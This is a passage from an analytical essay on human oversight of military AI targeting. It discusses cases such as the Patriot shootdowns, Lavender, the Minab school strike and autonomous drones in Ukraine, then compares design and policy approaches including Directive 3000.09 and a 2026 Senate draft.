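Armed forces could try to improve either the reviewer or the software. Suppose a careful reviewer, with more time and separate sources of information, catches 80 per cent of the mistakes. Or suppose better software makes only five mistakes, but its reviewer relaxes and rejects 10 per cent of the wrong targets and 2 per cent of the right ones.

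| Arrangement | Wrong targets attacked | Good targets lost | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software, no reviewer | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Original software, hurried reviewer | 7 | 4.5 | 7.6% |
| Original software, careful reviewer | 2 | 4.5 | 2.3% |
| Better software, no reviewer | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| Better software, relaxed reviewer | 4.5 | 1.9 | 4.6% |

The better software makes fewer mistakes on its own than the original software does with a hurried reviewer, so someone with technocentric views could fairly ask why the hurried reviewer is needed. A careful reviewer does better than either. But careful review takes time, and a headquarters that handles hundreds of targets a day may not be able to provide it for each one.

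The importance of hitting a valid target also varies. In an air campaign over a town, rejecting 4.5 valid targets to prevent three wrong strikes seems an easy choice, especially as staff can review the rejected targets the next day. If the targets are missiles approaching a ship, failing to intercept 4.5 of them could sink it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing the two crew members of a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot's software had misclassified both aircraft as enemy missiles.

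Horowitz and Kahn, drawing on sources that include the British inquiry into the first incident, attribute both incidents partly to failures in the automated systems that tracked aircraft and told friends from enemies. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error by the automated aid and continued because units habitually left the system on its automatic settings. The inquiry also thought that the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. It found that the Patriot crew's training had focused on recognising general threats and had not covered spotting false alarms well enough.

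It is much less clear how to divide the blame. Someone in the crew that fired on the Tornado could have refused, but had very little time, a screen that showed a missile, and training that encouraged the crew to believe the screen. We could call this automation bias, or we could say that the crew did what the army had prepared them to do, in which case the fault lies mostly with the people who chose the settings and the training. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction. They note that if an organisation instructs staff in its procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors are not really the operator's bias.

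The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Trusting the machine less would have helped in 2003 but done harm in 1988. In both cases the crew had minutes at most to work out whether the machine was wrong this time.

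### Target lists in Gaza

Reviewers of Israel's target lists should in principle have more time than operators facing an incoming missile, but whether they took that time is disputed. The Israeli military's use of the Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza is well established, unlike most of the claims about how people checked the results.

In the best-known account, published by the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024, intelligence officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name from the AI system Lavender, mainly to confirm the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied this, saying analysts had to examine each target independently.

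Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders chose to accept. They discuss this only in a footnote and say the controversy is outside their paper's scope, so the footnote does not settle the matter.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If the problem was that reviewers had only 20 seconds, the obvious remedy is to give them more time. If commanders had decided to accept weak evidence, a reviewer who spent an hour on each name and applied their standard correctly would still have approved many of the same people. Both accounts could be true, because an army that has lowered its standard of evidence needs less time to check that someone meets it. *International humanitarian law challenged by the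 use of military AI* (Malbec, 2026) treats Lavender as a case where human control erodes even though a human formally supervises the system.

If the alleged error rate of 10 per cent is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on Lavender's reported list were wrongly included, and our hurried reviewer would miss about 2,600 of them. But nobody outside the Israeli military has verified that rate, and a name on the list did not always lead to an attack, so these figures are not an estimate of how many people Israel killed by mistake.

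### The school at Minab

The strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is now the main example in arguments about AI and human supervision, partly because American forces were using Maven on a very large scale that day. But the fact that the strike took place during an AI-supported campaign does not show that AI caused it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the missile hit the school at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Early counts put the dead at 165 or 175 or more, while O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children. According to Just Security, the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate them. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the Pentagon opened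 a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment.

In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the site of the school. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November, according to O'Connor. Nearly everything known about the cause therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously.

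Those officials agree that the data was old, and Just Security traces the error to how the Defense Intelligence Agency had coded the target. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, but others missed it, and the military's computer systems did not pass the information to one another.

Accounts of the deadly school strike in Iran disagree about AI's role. Sources told the news site Semafor that people were to blame, not AI (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). But Bloomberg later reported too much trust in AI, and press accounts that O'Connor summarises also mention ignored warnings. When reporters asked in March whether AI had played a part, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment.

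These accounts may be describing different things, since AI could have contributed in at least three ways:

- The software might have picked out the school as a target by itself. None of these reports gives evidence of that.
- It might have taken the old entry from a database and passed it on as a current target, without showing its age.
- It might have made planning so fast that nobody stopped to compare the entry with recent images.

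The second and third would fit both a headline that blames people and a report that blames excessive trust in AI. Maven was certainly in a position to contribute to the strike. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield and proposed which unit should strike a target and with which munitions. But the old entry could equally have led to the same strike if it had been on a paper list, since armed forces bombed the wrong buildings because of outdated records long before they had Maven.

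The Washington hearing of 16 September 2026 did little to resolve this. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held it to discuss military AI and human rights in general, and the commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), does not mention Minab. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, so none of them spoke for the Pentagon. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep control when AI shortens the time to intervene. Their worry is reasonable, but it is not a finding about the school. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what Congress should ask the Defense Department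 about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

The available evidence about the reviewers is useful whatever role AI played. Semafor reported that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that there was plenty of public information about a school on the site. But reviewers who had only the outdated file would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. It is unclear whether anyone asked to compare old and new images. The reviewers would probably have approved the same strike even with another hour to read the same file.

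This would be an error of omission, in which nobody acted because nothing prompted them to. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not measure such errors, so the cadets' good scores are little reassurance about a case like Minab, where no adviser gave an opinion that a careful officer might have questioned.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that merely copies existing tasks could speed up that kind of error. He thinks failing to check the results afterwards is a bigger risk than having a machine make the decision.

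### Drones without a supervisor in Ukraine

Some drones have reportedly killed people in Ukraine without any human supervision. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. The claim that AI identified the targets comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said of the selected area that "we know everything will be dead". A manufacturer has an interest in making such a weapon sound effective, and his remark does not show how well the drones could distinguish soldiers from anyone else in the field.

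The evidence is better for the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 while searching for fuel tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that forensic analysis confirmed the drone had no link to an operator and showed that it steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It exploded after failing to clear a building.

It is not certain that AI caused those deaths. The drone may have recognised its target correctly but flown too low, which human pilots also do. Still, once the drone was operating on its own, nobody could intervene, whereas a person watching the video might have steered it away from the building or called off the attack on seeing people nearby.

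These attacks show how an armed force can lose the ability to judge a machine by its results, though not how well people supervise machines, since nobody was supervising. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when a drone flies behind enemy lines under jamming, its operators may be unable to establish what it saw or hit, even afterwards. Anyone who wants to rely on a good performance record instead of supervision needs that information as much as a supervisor would.

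Ukrainian engineers are less confident in these weapons than some of the publicity implies. A developer named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The outlet also cites Pentagon figures published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven fell below 30 per cent. Software has improved a great deal since then. An analyst who is right 84 per cent of the time can improve the output of a machine that is right 60 per cent of the time. If the machine reaches 95 per cent, the same analyst will often make its output worse, unless they have information that it lacks.

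### Better supervisors or better systems

Someone with anthropocentric views can read this evidence as a case for giving supervisors more time and better information. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did, which suggests that armed forces can train people to resist it. At Minab, the images that might have saved the school existed, and somebody had already written a note about the changes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official who also testified at the September hearing, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets and that mistakes will follow. On this reading, nobody has yet shown that human judgement fails in targeting, because armed forces have seldom given supervisors the time and information they need to exercise it.

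The evidence supports the demand for information better than the demand for time. Holbrook's participants had nothing to check the robot against, and the Minab reviewers reportedly had only the old file. Extra minutes help if a reviewer can use them to call another unit or look at yesterday's images. Kahn and colleagues cite recent research finding that the most effective designs make people verify the machine's output independently, and that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

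From a technocentric view, the same cases can be reasons to stop relying on the supervisor. The Patriot crews were present and had the authority to refuse, but three people died anyway. If supervisors relax as systems improve, their contribution shrinks just as armed forces come to depend on it. A weak human check can even do harm, because engineers may tolerate errors they expect an operator to catch, and the operator may assume the engineers have already removed them. It would be more honest to certify a system only after tests show an acceptable error rate without a reviewer, and only for the conditions tested.

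That argument is strong for air defence, where more time is rarely available. It is weaker for planned strikes on buildings, because a certificate covers the system as tested, while the target list changes every day. Maven's software could have passed every test and still delivered an entry that was years out of date. Officials would have to certify the data as well, throughout the war. At some point, people would have to compare old images with new ones, which is the work that supporters of human judgement want reviewers to do.

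The Minab reports also give some support to more automation. If the analyst's note went unread because computer systems did not exchange information, AI that searched every file for contradictions might have found it, and a person could then have decided what to do about the discrepancy. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

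Both readings depend on figures that the armed forces using these systems have not made public. The Pentagon and the Israeli military could record how often reviewers reject a recommendation, then investigate a sample of the approved and rejected targets. Until they publish such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven's and Lavender's reviewers are more like the hurried reviewer, who stops three mistakes in ten, or the careful one, who stops eight.

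## Where the framings lead to different designs

Designers' choices, made long before a reviewer starts work, largely determine whether the reviewer is hurried or careful. We can specify one invented system twice, once under each framing, to see how much the designs would differ.

### A system for finding rocket launchers

Suppose an army is under fire from truck-mounted rocket launchers hidden in a district of farmland and small towns. Surveillance drones send video to a headquarters, where software picks out vehicles that may be launchers. An armed drone then takes about ten minutes to reach each approved target, and the enemy often jams its radio link on the way.

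In a six-hour shift, the software picks out 30 vehicles as targets. It is wrong about one of the 20 in open country, which is a farm lorry, and about two of the ten in towns, which are harmless. If the one reviewer on duty has 20 minutes per vehicle, they do as well as the careful reviewer described earlier, catching 80 per cent of the software's mistakes and wrongly rejecting 5 per cent of the real targets.

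Designers with anthropocentric views could write most of their specification without these figures, but designers with technocentric views need them first, to decide which tasks to automate. Since most of the mistakes happen in towns, the technocentric designers would use the reviewer there.

Both teams would let software search the video and follow the vehicles. In the anthropocentric design, a person then decides whether each vehicle is a launcher and whether destroying it would justify the expected harm. In the technocentric design, the software itself confirms launchers in open country and sends the drone, within limits the commander has set, such as no people in view within 200 metres.

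The technocentric screen ranks the vehicles so the reviewer starts with those most likely to fire soon. The anthropocentric screen shows the evidence for each vehicle but hides the software's assessment until the reviewer has recorded their own, so they can't simply agree with it. The software still selects the 30 vehicles the reviewer sees, out of perhaps thousands.

Both teams want a confidence figure that has been tested, so that nine in ten vehicles marked "90 per cent" really are launchers. The anthropocentric team would also show reasons for doubt, such as a tarpaulin covering half the truck, because the reviewer could then ask for another camera angle. The technocentric team would keep those reasons only if they improved decisions in trials. After Minab, both teams should display the age of every image and file.

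If jamming cuts the link, the anthropocentric drone turns back because nobody could call off the attack. The technocentric drone follows whichever rule did best in trials, which might mean carrying on over farmland and turning back near a town. While the link holds, the teams disagree about little. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a review of interface design, recommends simple emergency controls and telling users promptly when the system's state changes. Neither team has reason to refuse these, or an automatic halt when snow or smoke creates untested conditions.

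| Choice | Anthropocentric design | Technocentric design | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tasks | Searching and tracking | Also confirming and attacking in open country | Partly |
| Ranking | Evidence first, software's verdict afterwards | Ranked list | No |
| Uncertainty | Tested confidence figure, plus reasons for doubt | Tested confidence figure | Partly |
| Review time | 20 minutes for every vehicle | 20 minutes in towns, none in open country | Partly |
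| Lost contact | Turn back | Carry on in open country, turn back near towns | Partly |
| Who or what can stop an attack | Reviewer, commander or automatic halt | The same | Yes |
| Log | Data, software version, decisions, reasons and results | The same | Yes |
| Proof needed before fielding | Legal review, and reviewers who catch planted mistakes and can explain their decisions | Legal review, and better results than the present method in each kind of terrain | Partly |

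### Launchers missed and wrong vehicles hit

At 20 minutes per vehicle, one reviewer can check only 18 of the 30 vehicles in a shift. The table shows the average results per shift, assuming that the 18 are a typical mix and that no vehicle drives away.

| Arrangement | Launchers attacked (of 27) | Wrong vehicles attacked (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 27 | 3 |
| Anthropocentric, one careful reviewer | 15.4 | 0.4 |
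| Anthropocentric, one reviewer rushed through all 30 | 25.7 | 2.1 |
| Technocentric, one careful reviewer in towns | 26.6 | 1.4 |
| Anthropocentric, two careful reviewers | 25.7 | 0.6 |

The main drawback of the anthropocentric design is that it is slower. About 11 launchers go unreviewed in each shift and remain free to fire, and the deaths their rockets cause matter as much as deaths in a wrongly targeted lorry. A commander would be tempted to hurry the reviewer through the whole list at 12 minutes per vehicle. If the reviewer then caught only 30 per cent of mistakes, like the hurried reviewer described earlier, the army would hit more wrong vehicles than under the technocentric design, with human approval logged for each one.

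The harm from the technocentric design is harder to see. On average, the drone destroys one farm lorry per shift without anyone having looked at it. The software classed the lorry as a launcher, so the log shows a successful attack, and nobody can notice the mistake unless investigators examine the wreck.

With a second reviewer, the army attacks almost as many launchers as under the technocentric design and makes fewer than half as many mistakes. The apparent conflict of principle may therefore be partly a shortage of trained staff. But extra reviewers can't help if the launchers drive off during the 20-minute review. If half of them did, the design with two reviewers would hit about 13 launchers and the technocentric one about 23. The army would then have to decide how many mistaken attacks it would accept to hit those ten extra launchers, which a trial can't determine.

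### Patterns of control

A person may still control the technocentric drone by setting its limits beforehand. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) examines when this is possible by describing five "team design patterns", or reusable ways of dividing work between people and machines. Each could preserve meaningful human control, the diplomats' standard, but only if the people involved have certain knowledge.

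In real-time control, an operator directs a machine that responds at once. The operator must understand what is happening around the machine, including what matters ethically and legally. In distributed real-time control, a team shares that understanding. The crew of an American Reaper drone, for example, often includes a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst as well as the pilot and sensor operator.

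In prior control, a person gives precise instructions in advance and must foresee every situation that could raise a moral question. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles for up to two hours looking for a radar with a particular signature and then attacks it. The time limit makes prediction easier for the user, and the weapon is not meant for cities. Van Diggelen and colleagues would see a possible loss of control if a drone on a planned route over a village came across an unexpected funeral procession.

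In goal-based control, the person sets a goal and the machine chooses how to reach it, so the person must also understand how the machine chooses. In the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, tiny drones use photographs of people's faces to hunt them. Van Diggelen and colleagues doubt that any operator could predict what such a drone would do in a crowd or with a half-hidden face, and conclude that people could not control it well enough. The fifth pattern is teaming, in which people and machines work together and communicate when they need to. Van Diggelen and colleagues thought teaming was not yet feasible, but AI agents have become far more capable since.

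The launcher system could use prior control in open country if the commander can foresee what the drone will meet there. At harvest time, when lorries fill the fields, it might have to go back to real-time control. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend the more complex patterns only where there is a compelling reason, such as speed, poor communications, the need for radio silence or the number of machines. They also warn that holding anyone responsible gets harder as more people share control and control becomes less direct.

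These patterns rest on an anthropocentric rule. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) states it more fully: humans must make all the moral decisions, though machines may carry them out. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that someone made at launch. It is much less clear who decides when a crewless ship attacks whatever it classifies as a threat, and the chapter leaves such cases to expert judgement. It also recommends defining a "moral operational design domain", the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably. For some weapons no such conditions exist, so the recommendation amounts to a ban on them.

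The researchers tested an early design with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town with unarmed robot dogs, searching for victims of an explosion. Several soldiers said that control was important but should not increase their workload, for instance by making them approve many of the robots' actions. Participants also felt less in control when they didn't know what a robot was doing out of sight. Their reaction suggests that designers who ask for approval at every step may lose the support of the people whose judgement they want to protect, though a small test with a simulated rescue mission can't establish how people reviewing air strikes would feel.

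*Meaningful Human Control* (van Diggelen, 2019), a set of slides for a NATO seminar, contrasted "techno-centric", "human-centric" and "collective" perspectives on AI. Its techno-centric solution was to program human values into the machine. The technocentric framing discussed here is broader, since a launcher detector can be accurate without human values programmed into it.

### Testing the reviewer with the software

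All the results for the launcher system depend on how well the reviewer performs, which testers often fail to measure. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), reporting in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* on a session at that year's summit on responsible military AI in Seoul, object that many systems rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, although nobody has properly tested whether people do so. Testers also tend to forget that a person may reject a correct answer. If users struggle to correct its errors, software that is 95 per cent reliable may do worse in practice than software that is 90 per cent reliable. Human-centred testing therefore treats the person as part of the system.

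Getting enough data is the hard part. Testers can run software on a huge number of images, but Helmer and colleagues expect most trials with people to include tens of participants at best. Suppose 30 reviewers each judge 20 vehicles. At 20 minutes per vehicle, this takes each reviewer nearly seven hours. If a tenth of the vehicles are harmless, the whole trial has only 60 mistakes to catch. If the reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent. Testers could plant more mistakes, but reviewers who expect them will be more suspicious than they would be in a real headquarters.

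This is a problem for the technocentric team, which wants to assign tasks according to differences that such a trial may be too small to detect. It is also a problem for the anthropocentric team, which won't know whether its reviewers are careful or hurried unless it measures them.

Helmer and colleagues add that testers usually bring in users late in development, when the design is hard to change, and that nobody has a validated way of simulating users instead. They also want systems to be retested, sometimes quickly and in the war zone, whenever their surroundings or use change.

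### Australia's method and Athena AI

Australian researchers have tried to address ethical risks much earlier in a project. In 2019, a three-day workshop in Canberra brought together 104 people from 45 organisations. They posted claims about ethical AI on an online platform and added evidence for and against them. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) sorts the results into five "facets": responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Participants had noticed that existing lists of principles could contradict one another, so the report offers questions and tools instead of another list.

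The tools are a checklist, a matrix for recording ethical risks and what the team will do about them, and a formal assurance plan for larger projects with serious ethical risks. The report does not represent official policy. *Case Study*, from DSTG, the Australian defence department's science agency, later applied the method to an imagined command system.

Either of the launcher teams could use these tools. One team would say that people control the system through a reviewer, and the other would say that they control it through tested limits. The method therefore can't settle a dispute between the framings, although it is good at revealing risks that a team has neglected.

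The method's main real-world example is Athena AI, an Australian product. Its developers designed it to recognise people and objects that nobody may attack, whereas most targeting software looks for things to attack. In the case study *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which shares its main title with the method, Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) explain that Athena looks for non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury, then warns the operator. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios that involved difficult decisions. Philosophers, lawyers and experts on how people use machines then helped the team write a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The operator can see the software's confidence level, and engineers can trace each neural network back to its training data.

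Bornstein is with the company, and the case study mostly describes a careful process, with much of the testing still to come. Bornstein later said in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* that government scientists had assessed Athena in an exercise with soldiers who direct air strikes. The scenario included civilians whose roles changed during the exercise, and Bornstein said that Athena led to faster and more lawful decisions. The reported result is encouraging, but it is the company's own account.

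Operators using a tool that only warns may come to read a screen without warnings as permission to attack. If Athena misses a red cross under a layer of dust, the operator may look less carefully than they would have without it. This weakens the case for thinking such a tool safer than one that recommends targets, which assumes that an operator who gets no warning is no worse off than before. To detect this loss of care, testers would have to compare operators with and without the software in cases where the software fails.

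Athena's purpose has also broadened. In a product sheet, Athena AI (2023) listed faster "sensor to effector" cycles (less time between seeing a target and striking it) as the first benefit and compliance with the law as the second. Skyborne (2023), a drone maker, advertised a similar gain in speed from using Athena on an armed drone. The American company SightLine has since bought Athena AI, and Defense Advancement lists fire control among Athena's uses. A tool for sparing people can also help an army attack faster, which brings back the problem of extra strikes.

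### Responsibility by design

GC REAIM, the international commission, also wants developers to start early. In September 2025 it proposed "responsibility by design", which means building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage, and into the armed forces that use it. It set out three guiding principles:

1. Military AI must comply with international law, guided by widely shared ethical principles.
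2. Developers must follow structured processes that protect human agency, so that ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions stays with human operators.
3. Institutions must give people the training and tools they need to make informed decisions.

The commission also recommends five activities throughout a system's life. For the launcher system, they would mean roughly this:

- Lawyers and ethicists identify the relevant requirements before anyone writes code, and check them again later.
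- The army records who is responsible for what, keeps an audit trail of data, settings and human interventions, and has a procedure for reporting incidents.
- Reviewers learn how the system can fail, and the army checks that they are ready to use it.
- Testing continues after fielding, with new checks after each significant update.
- The army assesses risks throughout, in more depth where the possible harm is greater.

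Two of the commission's suggested techniques would change what the reviewer sees. "Defeaters" are signals or outside evidence that give an operator grounds to question the software, such as a note that a suspected launcher has visited the same grain store every day. With "hard choice flagging", the software refers a decision to a person when no option is clearly better. This works only if the software detects what makes the choice hard, so it could flag a launcher parked beside a school bus only if it recognised the bus.

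Responsibility by design is clearly anthropocentric about who answers for an attack. Most of the work it requires is testing, monitoring and record-keeping, which a technocentric team would want anyway. The commission also accepts that the need for human oversight during an operation varies with the task, but it wants proportionality assessments to stay based on human judgement. It might therefore accept the technocentric drone over farmland if the commander had decided beforehand how much civilian harm would be acceptable, but it probably wouldn't accept a program that made that decision. Its principles leave open what an army should do if tests show that human reviewers make the results worse.

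The approach also contains a tension. The commission warns against leaving risks to end-users, who may be unable to fix a flawed system, yet it places ultimate responsibility for critical decisions on human operators. Suppose the reviewer approves an attack on a farm lorry that the software misidentified because it was trained on too few of them. The warning suggests blaming the developers, but the principle suggests blaming the reviewer. The commission recommends a formal map of everyone's duties, which could resolve this if the army drew it up before the attack.

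### The limits of lawful design

Zena Assaad, who teaches engineering in Canberra, and Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, both advised the commission. In *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025), they divide a system's life into four stages. The team identifies its legal obligations during planning, and during design it makes sure that people will be able to examine how the system reaches its results. During development, it builds the system and tests it against technical and legal requirements, and during deployment it trains operators in the technology and in their own legal accountability.

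Much of this is ordinary practice for conventional weapons, and Assaad and Dorsey ask why developers of military AI so often neglect it. They partly blame a commercial habit of releasing software quickly and fixing it later, which is far less acceptable when an error can kill someone.

They also think design has limits. Developers rarely build in safeguards for proportionality, and arguably can't. No data set or simulation fully captures a battlefield, particularly one that civilians keep moving through. A single legal review before fielding may become outdated, because a model can change as it learns and people can find new uses for it. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting.

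Assaad and Dorsey think Israel's Lavender and Gospel, their most telling example, could both in principle pass a legal review, because the main problem was how people used them and how many targets they produced. If that is right, they are too confident that their own method "will result in systems which are lawful". A legal review could approve the launcher system at 30 vehicles a shift without covering what would happen at 300, when spending 20 minutes on each would take 100 hours. A specification should therefore limit how many targets the system may recommend for each reviewer on duty, as well as how often it may be wrong.

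One response is to treat the design as never finished. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, connect governance, design, development and operation, so that experience in the field can change the software, the design and the rules. Their example is an urban base that uses rapid-fire guns to stop car bombs at its gate. The guns can fire automatically inside a set zone once a guard has given the order. If the guards notice that taxi drivers often speed up just before the gate, developers could retrain the software, designers could redraw the zone, and regulators could reconsider whether such guns belong in a city.

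This approach suits the sociotechnical view, because the guards' experience counts as evidence about the system. It also depends on someone noticing that the system's use has changed and having the authority to suspend the system. If officers began using the launcher software to find supply lorries, which look much more like farm lorries than launchers do, the old test results would no longer apply, even if nobody had changed the code.

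## Where the framings lead to different policies

If officers began using the launcher software against supply lorries, somebody would need the authority to stop them until testers had tried it on lorries. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), provides for this. It requires senior officials who have approved an autonomous weapon to review it again if its targets, surroundings or algorithms change substantially.

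Like most policies on military AI, the directive makes some demands on people and others on systems. The balance between them suggests which framing a policy leans towards, but the demands also need to be precise, because one that nobody could clearly fail to meet has little effect.

### Directive 3000.09 and its undefined standard

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "operator" and "unintended engagement" but not this phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the wording reflects the value of human judgement, but complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up an ambiguity from the 2012 version.

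The directive sets no minimum level of judgement, though there is a case for leaving the standard open, since a ship's gun and a drone over a town call for different amounts. The rule also concerns what a weapon's design makes possible, so a gun with a clear display and a working off switch could satisfy it even if the officer on watch never looked at the screen. Other provisions require people who authorise or operate these weapons to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, and require the armed services to certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement.

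The demands on systems are more specific. Tests must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input. A launcher drone that lost its radio link could therefore continue, but only within those limits, which is roughly the technocentric design.

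Even these demands lack numbers. The directive makes one official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but doesn't give any. It also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so someone must decide how many farm lorries the army may destroy by mistake to hit the launchers.

The directive's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons comes closest to a test of whether a human chose the target. A drone is semi-autonomous if it homes in on a particular column of launchers that a commander picked out, but autonomous if the commander tells it to attack any launcher of a certain model, because a type of target does not count as a "specific target group".

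A weapon's classification affects whether it needs senior review. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases by firing at objects in a sudden or massed attack. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need.

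The directive has large gaps. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone attacks abroad. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines and any system that is not a weapon. Software that only compiles a target list would probably fall outside it, so a bad list could lead to a strike like the one on the school in Minab without anyone breaching the directive.

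### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would make some of this stricter. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted the draft.

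The draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is a stronger demand than the directive's, because an officer who never looked at the screen would now put the department in breach. The committee also spelled out some of what the phrase involves:

- Human operators must be able to supervise the system and to intervene or end an attack.
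- The system must have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and give its controllers adequate monitoring data.
- The Pentagon must keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The effect of the first demand depends on whether supervision must be possible throughout an attack or only while communications work. If it must be possible throughout, the army could not send a drone into an area where it expected jamming. Otherwise, a stop button that worked at launch might be enough. A senator who wanted a human to be able to call off every attack would need to write that requirement into the bill.

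The committee would also put the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses would be especially useful, since an army that investigates only the strikes journalists find learns little about a system's weaknesses. The draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

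One provision is anthropocentric without qualification, because it would bar the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", however well the AI performed in tests. It would not bar AI from nuclear targeting, although a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the provision alone, software could still draw up the list of targets, leaving the president to decide only whether to launch.

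The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its text has no legal force unless both houses of Congress pass the same version and the president signs it. Until then, the directive's undefined standard still applies.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The committee also recommended a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced one, Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star headquarters. According to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), a memo of 30 November requires the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and sets a target of 1 October for an initial capability.

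Creating such a command requires legislation. The memo gives officials until the end of December to discuss the command's powers with Congress, and says the secretary can delegate existing authority if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

According to the memo, the command's mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means spending less on each drone than the enemy spends on stopping it. The mission statement does not mention human judgement. The command must still follow the directive, but its mission will strain the review process. If manufacturers change their drones' software every few weeks to keep up with enemy jamming, officials will often have to decide whether a change is substantial enough for a new review. Because the command's success depends on speed, it will have a strong incentive to treat changes as too minor to need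 one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can try to set limits too. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, in line with its January 2026 strategy, which requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

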